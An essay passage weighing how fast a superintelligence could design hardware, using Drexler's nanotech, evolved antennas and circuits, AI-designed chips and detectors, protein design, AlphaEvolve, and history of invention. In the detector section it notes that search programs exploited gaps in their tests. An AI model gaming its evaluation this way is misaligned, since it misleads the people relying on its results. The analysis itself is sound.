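Drexler had asked for an independent review, and the US National Research Council published one, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006. The committee first considered self-assembly, in which parts drift together and stick in the right arrangement without anyone placing them. It judged this feasible for materials and simple devices but saw a problem with complicated ones, because simple self-assembly cannot correct errors.

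If each step fails with probability p, the chance that n steps all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). With one failure per thousand steps, an object that takes 100 steps comes out right 90% of the time, but one that takes 10,000 steps comes out right about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and factories avoid this by checking and sorting parts along the way, and Drexler's design relied on spare parts and fault tolerance.

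The committee then reviewed experiments in placing molecules one at a time and found them encouraging. Researchers had carried out every step of a simple chemical reaction with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, and a team in Australia had put single phosphorus atoms into chosen places in a silicon crystal. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to making patterns as fine as single atoms, but it described a "vast gulf" between such slow experiments and mass production. If the smallest features factories could make kept halving in size every five years, they would reach the size of atoms in about 40 years.

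To make large objects, Drexler's machines would have to be very fast, almost error-free and almost perfectly energy-efficient. The National Research Council acknowledged that he and others had given technical arguments that this was attainable. But in its concluding paragraph, quoted in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2010), the council said that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates or efficiencies that such systems would reach. The qualities of their products, "while they can be calculated in theory, cannot be predicted with confidence." Nor could anyone predict the best path of research towards such systems. The council wanted funding to depend on researchers' ability to produce experimental demonstrations.

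Supporters of molecular manufacturing welcomed this, as the title of the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* suggests. The committee treated Drexler's calculations as a reason to do experiments, which is about as much as they could support. It did not accept them as a forecast, but unlike Smalley, it did not call Drexler's machines impossible.

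### Nanomachines without experiments

Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion from Drexler's work. He says we basically know from living cells and physics that advanced nanomachines are possible. Cells hold their proteins in shape mostly with weak forces, and machines with strong bonds throughout could be to bacteria as aeroplanes are to birds. He also thinks a superintelligence could develop working nanomachines from existing knowledge with hardly any laboratory work. This matters to his argument about the dangers of AI, because an AI with such machines would soon not need human workers.

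Critics mostly accept that some such machine may be possible, but not that it would work the first time. An experienced engineer can design a complex circuit board that works when first built, because manufacturers have tested every chip on it and published how each one behaves. Most parts of a nanomachine have never existed, so nobody has tested them. A designer would have to measure their behavior, and experiments on other things would reveal little about it.

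A superintelligence could try to calculate the behaviour instead. But simulating so many electrons exactly takes too much computation, and someone would usually have to check any approximations against experiments.

Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would have failed for proteins. In 2008, he says, people told him that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold, which is far from a superintelligence, has since predicted the shapes of a great many natural proteins. At the time, he had claimed only that a superintelligence could choose proteins whose folding was unusually easy to predict.

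This is a good reply to the argument that a calculation is hopeless because it looks complicated. But AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory measurements, and no such archive exists for diamond machinery.

### Ten months with diamond

The Nanofactory Collaboration, whose leading members were Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, began trying to turn Drexler's idea into a laboratory programme in the early 2000s. It planned to build with diamond and hoped to have commercial factories by 2030. Nearly all of its publications were theoretical.

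One of them examined a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. According to the calculations, the carbon would bond readily to the surface but would also stay attached to the tool. Pulling the tool away would take less energy if the carbon came with it than if the carbon stayed behind. This is close to Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. In simulations of the better version, the tool left the carbon in place one time in five. In a later, more elaborate simulation, also by supporters of the idea, it succeeded every time.

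Two simulations of the same tool gave success rates of 20% and 100%. A superintelligence might have known which to trust, or might have made a better simulation. For human researchers, the obvious way to find out how well the tool worked was to try it.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. He had criticised Drexler's proposals in 2004, but thought the research worth doing. His team began in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got only a few blurred images of the surface. Without sharp images, nobody could tell whether a tool had placed its carbon. The team never tested the carbon tool. It switched to silicon, where it flipped pairs of atoms back and forth by mechanical force alone.

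The trouble came largely from the microscope's tip. On silicon, a researcher can often repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond's hardness had made it attractive in theoretical designs, but it also made this repair impossible, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back.

The theorists' calculations about the tool did not show that the microscope would be the obstacle. But Moriarty had warned in 2004 that preparing a good tip takes great patience, and that molecules often stick to it permanently. Someone who had read all the relevant papers and talked to users of these microscopes might have expected trouble and started with silicon. That would have saved most of a year, but experiments would still have been necessary.

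It was also a small effort, and one team's ten months of work is weak evidence of what a thousand laboratories could do. Still, Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet used such microscopes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, 33 years after researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms.

### Getting by with fewer experiments

Defenders of the rapid route suggest several ways to reduce the number of experiments, one of which is to read existing data more closely. For example, the way water warms as it absorbs heat depends on how huge numbers of molecules interact, so old measurements of water can test a new approximation of those interactions without a new experiment. A superintelligence could check its methods against thousands of such results. But scientists produced those results for other purposes, in different laboratories with different equipment.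 Several theories may fit all of them and still disagree about how a part that nobody has made would behave.

Another way is to choose designs that are easy to predict. Chip designers simulate a single transistor in detail, then treat it as a simple switch when they design the circuit. If a superintelligence found a few molecular parts that were stiff, stable and unaffected by their neighbours, it would need detailed calculations only for those parts, and could combine them freely. This is probably the defenders' best argument, and it fits Drexler's preference for large safety margins. But somebody has to confirm that the parts do not affect one another, and the Collaboration's calculations suggested that two of its carbon tools would fuse if they touched.

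The designer can also choose experiments that reveal as much as possible. Suppose there are a billion equally likely accounts of how a part behaves, and each experiment has a yes-or-no result. If every experiment rules out half of the remaining accounts, 30 experiments are enough. If each rules out only a quarter, it takes 72, and if each rules out 1%, about 2,060. So a superintelligence might need only slightly fewer experiments than people do, or about 70 times fewer, depending on how well people choose theirs. An instrument that returns a detailed image could reduce the number further.

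This sum has two weaknesses as a forecast. The best choice for each experiment depends on the result of the last, so 30 experiments at two weeks each would take more than a year. The sum also assumes that one of the billion accounts is true. If a tip breaks in a way that nobody has considered, the designer has to think of new accounts and start ruling those out.

Human technicians need not limit the pace as much as they do now. Defenders imagine a million superintelligences directing a cooperative country's laboratories, with people doing only the manual work. The superintelligences could build automated laboratories, but that would also take time, more than a year according to sceptics.

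In one exchange, the defender and the sceptic both gave a chance of about 95% that physics allows some self-copying machinery more impressive than bacteria, but they differed on how soon it could be built. The defender gave a chance of about 50% that a million superintelligences could build something of the kind within a few years, and admitted that no calculation supported this number. The sceptic did not think they could do it in a year with the Earth's resources.

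### What a paper design leaves out

In 2003 Drexler compared his studies to those of spaceflight before Sputnik, and Baum printed the comparison in full. It is a fair one, and it shows how much a paper design can prove. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation

Δv = u · ln(m₀/m₁),

where Δv is the speed a rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its masses before and after burning its fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4, so the rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much full as empty. That is difficult but not absurd. Anyone who followed the argument could know that spaceflight was possible long before anyone could do it.

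An engineer could not have used Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation to predict that reaching orbit would take 54 years, or how many rockets would fail. SpaceX's first three Falcon 1 rockets failed between 2006 and 2008, about a century after Tsiolkovsky published the equation. The first was lost to a fuel leak that the company traced to a corroded nut.

Drexler's other comparison, with early calculations of nuclear chain reactions, is more encouraging for the defenders. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, worked the first time, at close to the size they had predicted. But they had already built more than a dozen smaller piles of graphite and uranium, none able to sustain a reaction, to measure how neutrons behaved in them. Fermi could predict how the full reactor would behave because of those measurements. A superintelligence might have needed fewer test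 piles, but Fermi's success doesn't show that it could have done without them.

Forecasts based on paper designs for nanotechnology have already failed. In 1995 Drexler suggested 2015 as a rough date for molecular manufacturing, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would come by 2010 at the latest. Both dates passed without it, although nobody has shown that physics rules out the kind described in *Nanosystems*. Even if Drexler's calculations are right about what such machines would do, they don't settle whether building the first one would take thirty experiments or thirty thousand.

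## Tests of machine-made designs against human ones

A design on paper doesn't show whether the device would work, but engineers can build and measure some machine-made designs. None of the machine designers tested so far is a superintelligence. Most are programs that search through a great many options, and some of the newer ones use neural networks to select which options to try.

A fair test would compare the machine's design with the best human design on an agreed measure. It would also report the first-round success rate, the share of designs that work when first built and tested. Few tests so far have done both.

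### An evolved antenna and an evolved circuit

In March 2006 NASA launched three satellites, each about half a metre across, with an antenna shaped like a bent paper clip. Linden, Hornby and colleagues had designed the antenna with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that scores a set of designs, keeps the best and alters them to make the next set. Each design was a list of instructions to add a length of wire or turn by some angle. A simulator calculated how each antenna would radiate. The program looked for the design with the smallest product of three penalties: one for power reflected back into the radio, one for weak signals in the required directions, and one for uneven coverage.

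A contractor had already designed an antenna for the mission by conventional methods. Each satellite carries two antennas. On a mock-up, two of the contractor's antennas reached 38% efficiency, one contractor antenna paired with one evolved antenna reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and make, and the contractor's took about five.

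The team's first evolved antenna met the original requirements, but NASA then moved the satellites to a lower orbit. The antenna's four identical arms left a blind spot directly above it, which was unacceptable in the new orbit. The team told the program to search for single-arm antennas instead and had a replacement within a month. According to Tech Briefs, the team built and tested two new prototypes, and NASA approved one for flight.

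People still chose the kind of antenna, and they ruled out branching wires after finding them hard to make precisely. The 93% figure is better than that of one contractor's antenna, which may not have been the best that human engineers could do.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, described an experiment that used no simulator. He took a chip whose cells a computer can rewire, and used an evolutionary algorithm to set the 1,800 bits that controlled 100 of the cells. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one without a clock, which many people thought was impossible. The task is hard because each cell reacts in under five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the 10-kilohertz signal lasts at least 20,000 times as long.

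The program tried every candidate on the real chip for about five seconds. After 5,000 generations of 50 candidates, which took two to three weeks, the circuit appeared to work perfectly. Only 32 of the cells mattered. A few of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

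Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, where it lost about 7% of its score. Another circuit from the same population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. This result is milder than the story people often tell, in which the circuit failed on every other chip, though Thompson did expect chips to differ. The circuit worked over the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved and began to make mistakes outside it. Thompson proposed evolving the next circuit on about ten chips at once, each at a different temperature, so that it could not depend on the quirks of one.

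He also thought a human designer would have needed much more silicon for the same task, but he had no human design for comparison.

### Wireless chips that their designers can't explain

Radio engineers now use similar methods to shape the metal that carries signals around a circuit. In inverse design, the engineer specifies what a part should do, and a computer searches for a shape that does it.

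Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, applied this to an amplifier for radio transmitters. A Doherty amplifier contains two smaller amplifiers, one of which turns on only when the signal is strong, so that less power is wasted when it is weak. The team divided the network that connects the two, which is the hard part, into 15 × 15 pixels, each either metal or empty. This allows 2²²⁵, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷, patterns. They simulated 5,000 of these and trained a neural network to predict the simulator's results. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for good patterns, using the neural network because it was much faster than the simulator.

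The finished amplifier behaved much as the simulation had predicted. The table compares it with four other recent designs that the team lists.

| Amplifier | Frequencies (gigahertz) | Efficiency at full power | Efficiency at a quarter of full power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | 1.9–2.5 | 51–63% | 48–54% |
| Rival from 2025 | 0.8–1.6 | 63–66% | 48–57% |
| Rival from 2023 | 3.0–3.5 | 51–55% | 43–45% |
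| Another rival from 2023 | 3.3–3.9 | 48–53% | 34–45% |
| Rival from 2020 | 3.0–3.5 | 60–74% | 50–64% |

The new amplifier's efficiency is competitive but not superhuman. After digital correction, it leaked less signal into neighbouring channels than the three rivals with a published figure. The comparison is rough because the rivals work at other frequencies and use different circuits. The team describes only one amplifier, which worked, so we can't estimate how often the method succeeds. People had invented the inverted Doherty amplifier by 2007, so the machine supplied only the pattern of metal.

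*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), an article from the University of Southern California's engineering school, describes a program by Vinay Chenna, a PhD student there, and his professor, Hossein Hashemi. The program starts from a simple shape such as a spiral and flips one pixel at a time between metal and empty space, on up to seven layers. It simulates the circuit after each change and undoes the change if performance didn't improve. One component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts. The program uses no neural network, because Chenna calculated that generating the training data for so many layers would take decades.

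A commercial factory has made the chips. Some of the power amplifiers are more than 30% efficient at the high frequencies that car radar uses, and the researchers say the method takes days or two weeks instead of six months to a year. Chenna and Hashemi both believe the designs are better than what people could do, but Gruet doesn't give an efficiency figure for human-designed amplifiers to compare with the 30%, or say how many chips failed.

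Neither man can explain why the shapes work, though Hashemi has designed such chips for nearly 30 years and says he often asks himself. The underlying physics is understood, since the simulator solves the known equations of electromagnetism for each pattern. But the designers have no short explanation that they could reuse on the next chip, so they have to run a new search each time. This is acceptable to an engineer who only needs a working chip. It is riskier when the simulator might be wrong, because it is hard to guess what could break a design without knowing why it works.

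### Gravitational-wave detectors

LIGO, an American observatory, detects gravitational waves by comparing laser light from two arms, each 4 kilometres long. A detector of this kind with only ten mirrors and beamsplitters can be laid out in more than 100 million ways. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better layouts with a program called Urania.

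A computer can't easily improve a layout by small steps if every step adds or removes a whole mirror. The team therefore started with a grid that contains far more mirrors than a detector needs. A mirror that lets all light through has no effect on the layout. By gradually changing how much light each mirror reflects, Urania could move smoothly from one layout to another. The largest grid had 463 adjustable parameters. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

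The human design in the comparison was LIGO Voyager, a proposed upgrade. Krenn and colleagues first had a computer tune more than 50 of Voyager's settings, so Urania could beat it only with a better layout. This makes the comparison one of the fairest in the field. Urania found more than 50 designs that beat the tuned Voyager in simulation. For waves from neutron stars that have just merged, the best was on average 4.1 times as sensitive, so it could detect them 4.1 times as far away, in about 69 (4.1³) times the volume of space. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a later account by the same team, puts the increase in volume at about 50 times. For supernovae, the average gain in sensitivity was 1.6 times.

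All of these gains come from simulations, so there is no first-round success rate. The main comparison left out thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in the mirrors. When the team calculated it for simplified versions of the designs, some had far too much. They raised the minimum distance between mirrors from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and reran the optimisation, but the general-purpose design would still need better mirror coatings to give its full benefit. Caltech Experimental Gravity lists other effects missing from the model, including ground vibration and the noise from keeping mirrors aligned. Some beamsplitters would also have to reflect the right share of light to within about 0.1%.

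Urania sometimes produced designs that exploited gaps in its test. The team scored each design at 100 frequencies because, with fewer, the program produced detectors that were extremely sensitive at the tested frequencies but useless between them. Thompson's circuit had similarly worked only near the temperatures at which it was tested. A search program optimises whatever the test measures, so a person has to check what the test leaves out.

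The physicists could explain some of Urania's designs. They removed every part that made little difference and studied three of the simplified designs. In the one for supernovae, light pushes on 10-gram mirrors, and their movement amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Physicists already knew this effect, called an optical spring, from the standard layout, and Krenn and colleagues call the new arrangement a generalisation of it. Caltech Experimental Gravity's claim that the best designs contain "entirely new physics ideas" seems too strong for this example. Krenn says in *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, that people's task is now to understand what the machine has done.

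In one case, the neutron-star design, the team gave up half the sensitivity to make the design simple enough to understand. This cuts the volume of space it covers to an eighth.

Engineers have already used machine learning to improve a real detector. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory* (2025) reports a test of control software, trained by trial and error, at LIGO's site in Livingston, Louisiana. The software reduced noise from the control system more than 30-fold between 10 and 30 hertz. The engineers could test it on the existing detector without building anything, whereas Urania's layouts would need new optics first.

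### The dispute over chip layout

Researchers can disagree about how good the human design was, or whether a rival method got a fair chance. Chip designers have to place large blocks of memory so that the wires between components stay short. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning program could do this in under six hours, with layouts at least as good as those of human experts.

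In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego, including Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method as closely as it could. In its tests, older methods such as commercial software and simulated annealing usually did better. Simulated annealing makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not first trained the program on other chips and had given it far less computing power.

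Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because the chips in Google's original comparison are trade secrets. Google has since used the program's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips. This is good evidence that the layouts work, but it doesn't show how well the older methods would have done on the same chips with the same computing power.

Commercial figures have a similar problem. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that more than 100 chip designs have gone to production using an optimisation tool from Synopsys, a chip-design software company. Synopsys says the tool cut power use by up to 25%, but that is the best result among cases the company chose to report.

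### Proteins: counting the failures

Protein designers report first-round success rates more often than other engineers do, because they can order and test hundreds of designs at once. Much of this work is on binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. A good binder can be the starting point for a drug.

In 2022 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published a method for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. It required testing tens of thousands of designs for each target, and usually fewer than 1% bound. A year later the laboratory introduced RFdiffusion, a neural network that turns random noise into protein shapes. Across five targets, 19% of its designs bound, with fewer than 100 tested for each target. At that rate, a laboratory needs to test about five designs on average to find one that binds, instead of more than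 100.

Success rates still vary greatly between targets. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its program AlphaProteo had success rates between 9% and 88% on seven targets and no success on an eighth.

These designs are mostly compared with those of older software, since nobody can design a binding protein by hand. Biologists can often explain in outline why the successful ones work. The finished protein's measured shape tends to match the design closely, and its surface fits the target. The programs learned what fits from the same archive of measured structures that made AlphaFold possible.

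Enzymes are harder to design than proteins that only bind to a molecule, because they must also make a reaction happen. In 2025 Baker's laboratory reported designed enzymes that split a test molecule with an efficiency of about 2 × 10⁵ per molar per second, the standard unit for comparing enzymes. The fastest natural enzymes reach between 10⁸ and 10⁹, which makes them hundreds or thousands of times more efficient. The researchers had also picked a test molecule that splits easily.

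### Where a computer can check the answer

In software and mathematics, a program can often check a proposed solution in seconds. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, depends on this. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model changes some of the best programs found so far, and an evaluator, which the user normally provides, scores the results. The better programs go on to the next round.

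AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers, using 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers, and anyone can check it by expanding the algebra. The method taught in schools needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice gives 7 × 7, or 49, for 4 × 4 matrices.

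Saving one multiplication in 49 is a reduction of only 2%, but it compounds for larger matrices. A computer can divide a large matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, divide each block the same way, and so on. Matrices 1,024 numbers wide need five levels of division, so the number of multiplications falls from 49⁵ to 48⁵, or by about 10%. This doesn't make a real computer 10% faster, because additions and moving data also take time.

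People still do much of the work. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer has to provide instructions, a first version of the code and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Once people have set up a problem this way, which program they run on it seems to matter less. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a free alternative that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

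When a system's answers are easy to check, its failures can easily be counted alongside its best results. Epoch AI, a research institute, did this in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026). It gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a fixed budget and 68 open problems. The model solved two, or 3%. Solving two problems that nobody had solved before is an achievement, but reporting only those successes would have given a very different impression.

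In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when a computer has checked a proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. Calculating the model's success rate would also require knowing how many problems it attempted.

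Code is just as easy to test, because anyone can time the old and new versions and compare their outputs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a 52-fold speed-up of training code. The gain depends heavily on how slow the first version was, so the new code is not necessarily 52 times faster than an expert's best version.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

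Both accounts could be true. "Helped" could mean that Claude had the decisive idea or that it tidied up a nearly finished analysis. To judge Claude's contribution, we would need to know what the Copenhagen group already believed when it shared its findings, what Claude added, and how soon the group would have reached the conclusion alone. Showing that the conclusion was correct would not settle this, since it might already have been in the material Claude received.

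A better test would give the model only the measurements, without the researchers' interpretation. If it reached the same conclusion, and had not seen that conclusion in its training data, the idea would be its own. But Claude would still be relying on measurements made by others, so even if it had the decisive idea, the case might support Kelly's view that thinking depends on data that take years to collect. The case also involves discovery, so it provides little evidence about whether Claude could design an enzyme.

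### More search or better ideas

Most of the machine-made gains came from searching more options within physics that people already understood. Testing designs at random has steeply diminishing returns. If the quality of random designs follows a bell curve, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. The programs do much better because they build on good designs they have already found, and some also use a neural network or a language model to guide the search.

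New principles are rarer. The supernova detector is probably the best example, since physicists could extract an idea from it and use it elsewhere. Thompson's circuit used an effect that engineers normally try to suppress, but nobody could write down a rule for using it. The wireless chips may contain principles that nobody has noticed yet. A superintelligence might be much better at finding them, and so might need fewer searches.

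Krenn and colleagues name three conditions under which their kind of search can succeed: an enormous number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear definition of success. Antennas and amplifiers meet all three. No such simulator exists for batteries that must last ten years, so the successes in this section are weak evidence about batteries. They suggest that if a superintelligence could build good simulators for such problems, it would find a great many better designs.

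The published record also makes machine designers look better than they are. Researchers choose problems that suit their methods and are less likely to write about designs that fail. Even a team that builds several good designs and reports the best one will exaggerate a little. Suppose ten amplifiers are equally efficient, but measurement errors have a standard deviation of three percentage points. The best reading will on average be 4.6 points too high. Measuring the winner again would remove this error, but not the bias from unpublished failures.

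These tests are also biased toward understating how far design can be pushed, because the programs are far less capable than a superintelligence and most of them handled one narrow kind of design. So their failures don't show where the limit is, even in a field where people have tested them thoroughly.

A fairer test of hardware would copy what Epoch did with mathematics. Organisers could list 20 amplifiers that nobody has designed yet, and give the same list and budget to a program and to a team of experienced engineers. A factory would then make all 40 designs, and the organisers would publish every measurement. This would be fairly cheap for antennas, but building even one gravitational-wave detector would cost too much.

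## What has held back invention, before AI and with it

Today's search programs do best where a computer can test each option in seconds. Most inventors have never been able to test ideas that quickly, and there is historical evidence for both a shortage of ideas and a shortage of trials. AI has made design quick in a few fields, so we can begin to see which step is now slowest.

### Discoveries that came late

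Amodei uses biology to argue that ideas are scarce. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. A tiny number of people make most of them, often repeatedly, and many were made years after they became possible. Many also came from small, unfashionable projects, which suggests that a lack of money wasn't what held them back.

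Luck can't easily explain why the same people keep succeeding. If 1,000 equally able biologists shared 50 discoveries at random, on average only about one of them would make two or more. But a biologist who makes one great discovery then gets more money, better equipment and stronger students, so resources could explain part of the pattern. Small projects also look better in hindsight than they should, because people tend to forget the ones that failed.

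The 25-year delay before CRISPR is weaker evidence than it looks. In 1987 researchers in Japan noticed strange repeated DNA in a bacterium but did not know what it did. In 2005 three groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. Earlier searches had found no match because the databases contained too few viruses. In 2007 an experiment on yogurt bacteria confirmed that the system gives immunity to viruses, and by 2012 researchers had turned it into a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place.

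So for much of the 25 years, biologists lacked a vital piece of data. A superintelligence reading the journals in 1990 might have guessed that the repeats were worth studying and asked for more sequencing. In 2007 it might have worked out the whole idea and saved a few years.

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a better example of an idea that came later than it could have. Some medical papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others had reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off blood to the fingers in the cold, often have unusually viscous blood. Hardly anyone had connected the two findings. Swanson did in 1986 and suggested that fish oil might help these patients. A small clinical trial in 1989 gave his suggestion some support.

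An AI that had read every journal could look for many more such pairs. But a million published findings make about 500 billion pairs, so it would need good judgement to pick the few that are worth a trial.

### Two months with a wind tunnel

Testing set the pace for the Wright brothers. Engineers of their day calculated the lift of a wing as

L = k · S · V² · C,

where S is the wing's area, V is the speed of the air, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant that reflects the density of air. In 1901 the Wrights' new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They had used an 18th-century value for k of 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour), but the true value is about 0.0033. This error alone would have left them with two thirds of the expected lift. C must therefore have been only about half the value they had taken from the tables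 of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot who had measured a wing of a different shape.

That autumn they built a wooden box with a fan at one end and a balance inside, and in about two months they tested up to 200 miniature wings. The glider they designed from the results flew well in 1902, and they made hundreds of flights in it to learn how to steer. In December 1903 they flew with an engine.

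The Wrights could not have worked out the numbers they needed by thinking harder about Lilienthal's tables, but they found a faster way to collect data. They had been testing one new glider a year on the coast of North Carolina, and their wind tunnel let them test several wings a day. This is the kind of shortcut Amodei means by routing around a limit. A superintelligence might also have distrusted the old value of k from the start, since Samuel Langley and others had already measured lower values.

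### More research for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the resulting decline in research productivity at about 6.8% a year, so productivity halves every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found declines across a range of industries, products and firms. The blog Nintil mentions a later study that used the same method and also found declines outside the United States.

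The fall in research productivity reported in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is just as consistent with a shortage of trials as with a shortage of ideas. Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so extra spending on test equipment lowers measured productivity as much as the same spending on physicists.

The fall in research productivity also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Each doubling adds as many transistors as all the earlier doublings combined, so researchers have become far more productive if progress is measured by the number of transistors added. Felten and his critics had the same disagreement about how to measure progress in chess ratings.

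A field with these figures has to double its research effort every ten years to keep growing at the same rate. An AI workforce could supply many times that increase if the field needs more researchers, but less easily if it needs more laboratories.

### Brains or accumulated culture

People often cite human success as evidence that intelligence is powerful. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and we have been to the moon, so a mind that exceeded ours by as much might do things we can't imagine.

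The forum essay *Limits to Learning* disputes this. It draws on *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that humans succeed mainly because they copy one another and so accumulate what earlier generations learned.

One of Henrich's examples is manioc, a root crop that can release cyanide. People in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave it for days before baking it. Boiling alone removes most of the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but the remaining poison can do harm over many years. A cook could not easily have learned from her own experience that the extra steps were worthwhile, but people copied the method without knowing why it worked.

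The essay's best evidence is that people 10,000 years ago had brains like ours but far simpler technology. The growth since then has mostly been in knowledge. But the essay goes too far when it puts the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none". Chimpanzees raised in human homes have absorbed very little of the culture around them. The essay says this is because they lack our instinct to imitate, which may be part of the reason. But it also says that larger neural networks learn more from the same data, and that the same is probably true of brains.

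If individual intelligence matters most for invention, a superintelligence would gain directly from being cleverer. If culture matters most, an AI still starts with most of the written record, more than any person could read in a lifetime, and its copies can share what they learn without years of schooling. But it would have to add to that record as people did, by trying things that mostly fail. *Limits to Learning* contrasts this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days. The program could play as many games against itself as needed, and few engineers can run trials so easily.

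The essay offers readers a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper of the next 50 years. Most engineers would probably be wise to take the papers. But someone has to do the research behind those papers, and the question is how much faster a superintelligence could do it.

### Written knowledge in untrained hands

The written record leaves out much of what skilled people do with their hands. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI could make up for this. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on a series of tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the best chatbots of the time as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

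The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. In growing cells, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers afterwards added an analysis of all the tasks together, and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

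Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Keeping cells free of contamination, or judging by eye whether they are healthy, is probably easier to learn from a video than from text. The chatbots also often gave wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, which a beginner may not notice.

AI helped much more with biology problems that people could solve at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The models often did even better alone, so the beginners weren't getting the best out of them.

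Both studies used models from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory trial with newer ones. A superintelligence could also direct experienced technicians or robots instead of beginners. But if nobody has written down or filmed a skill, a model can't learn it from its training data. It would need to work the skill out by experiment or learn it from people who have it.

### Drugs

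Drug companies have already used AI to speed up the design step. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a target in the body and design rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, this took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. But *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. If the earlier work normally takes four and a half years, saving three years shortens the whole process by about 23%, and a designer that needed no time would shorten it by 35%.

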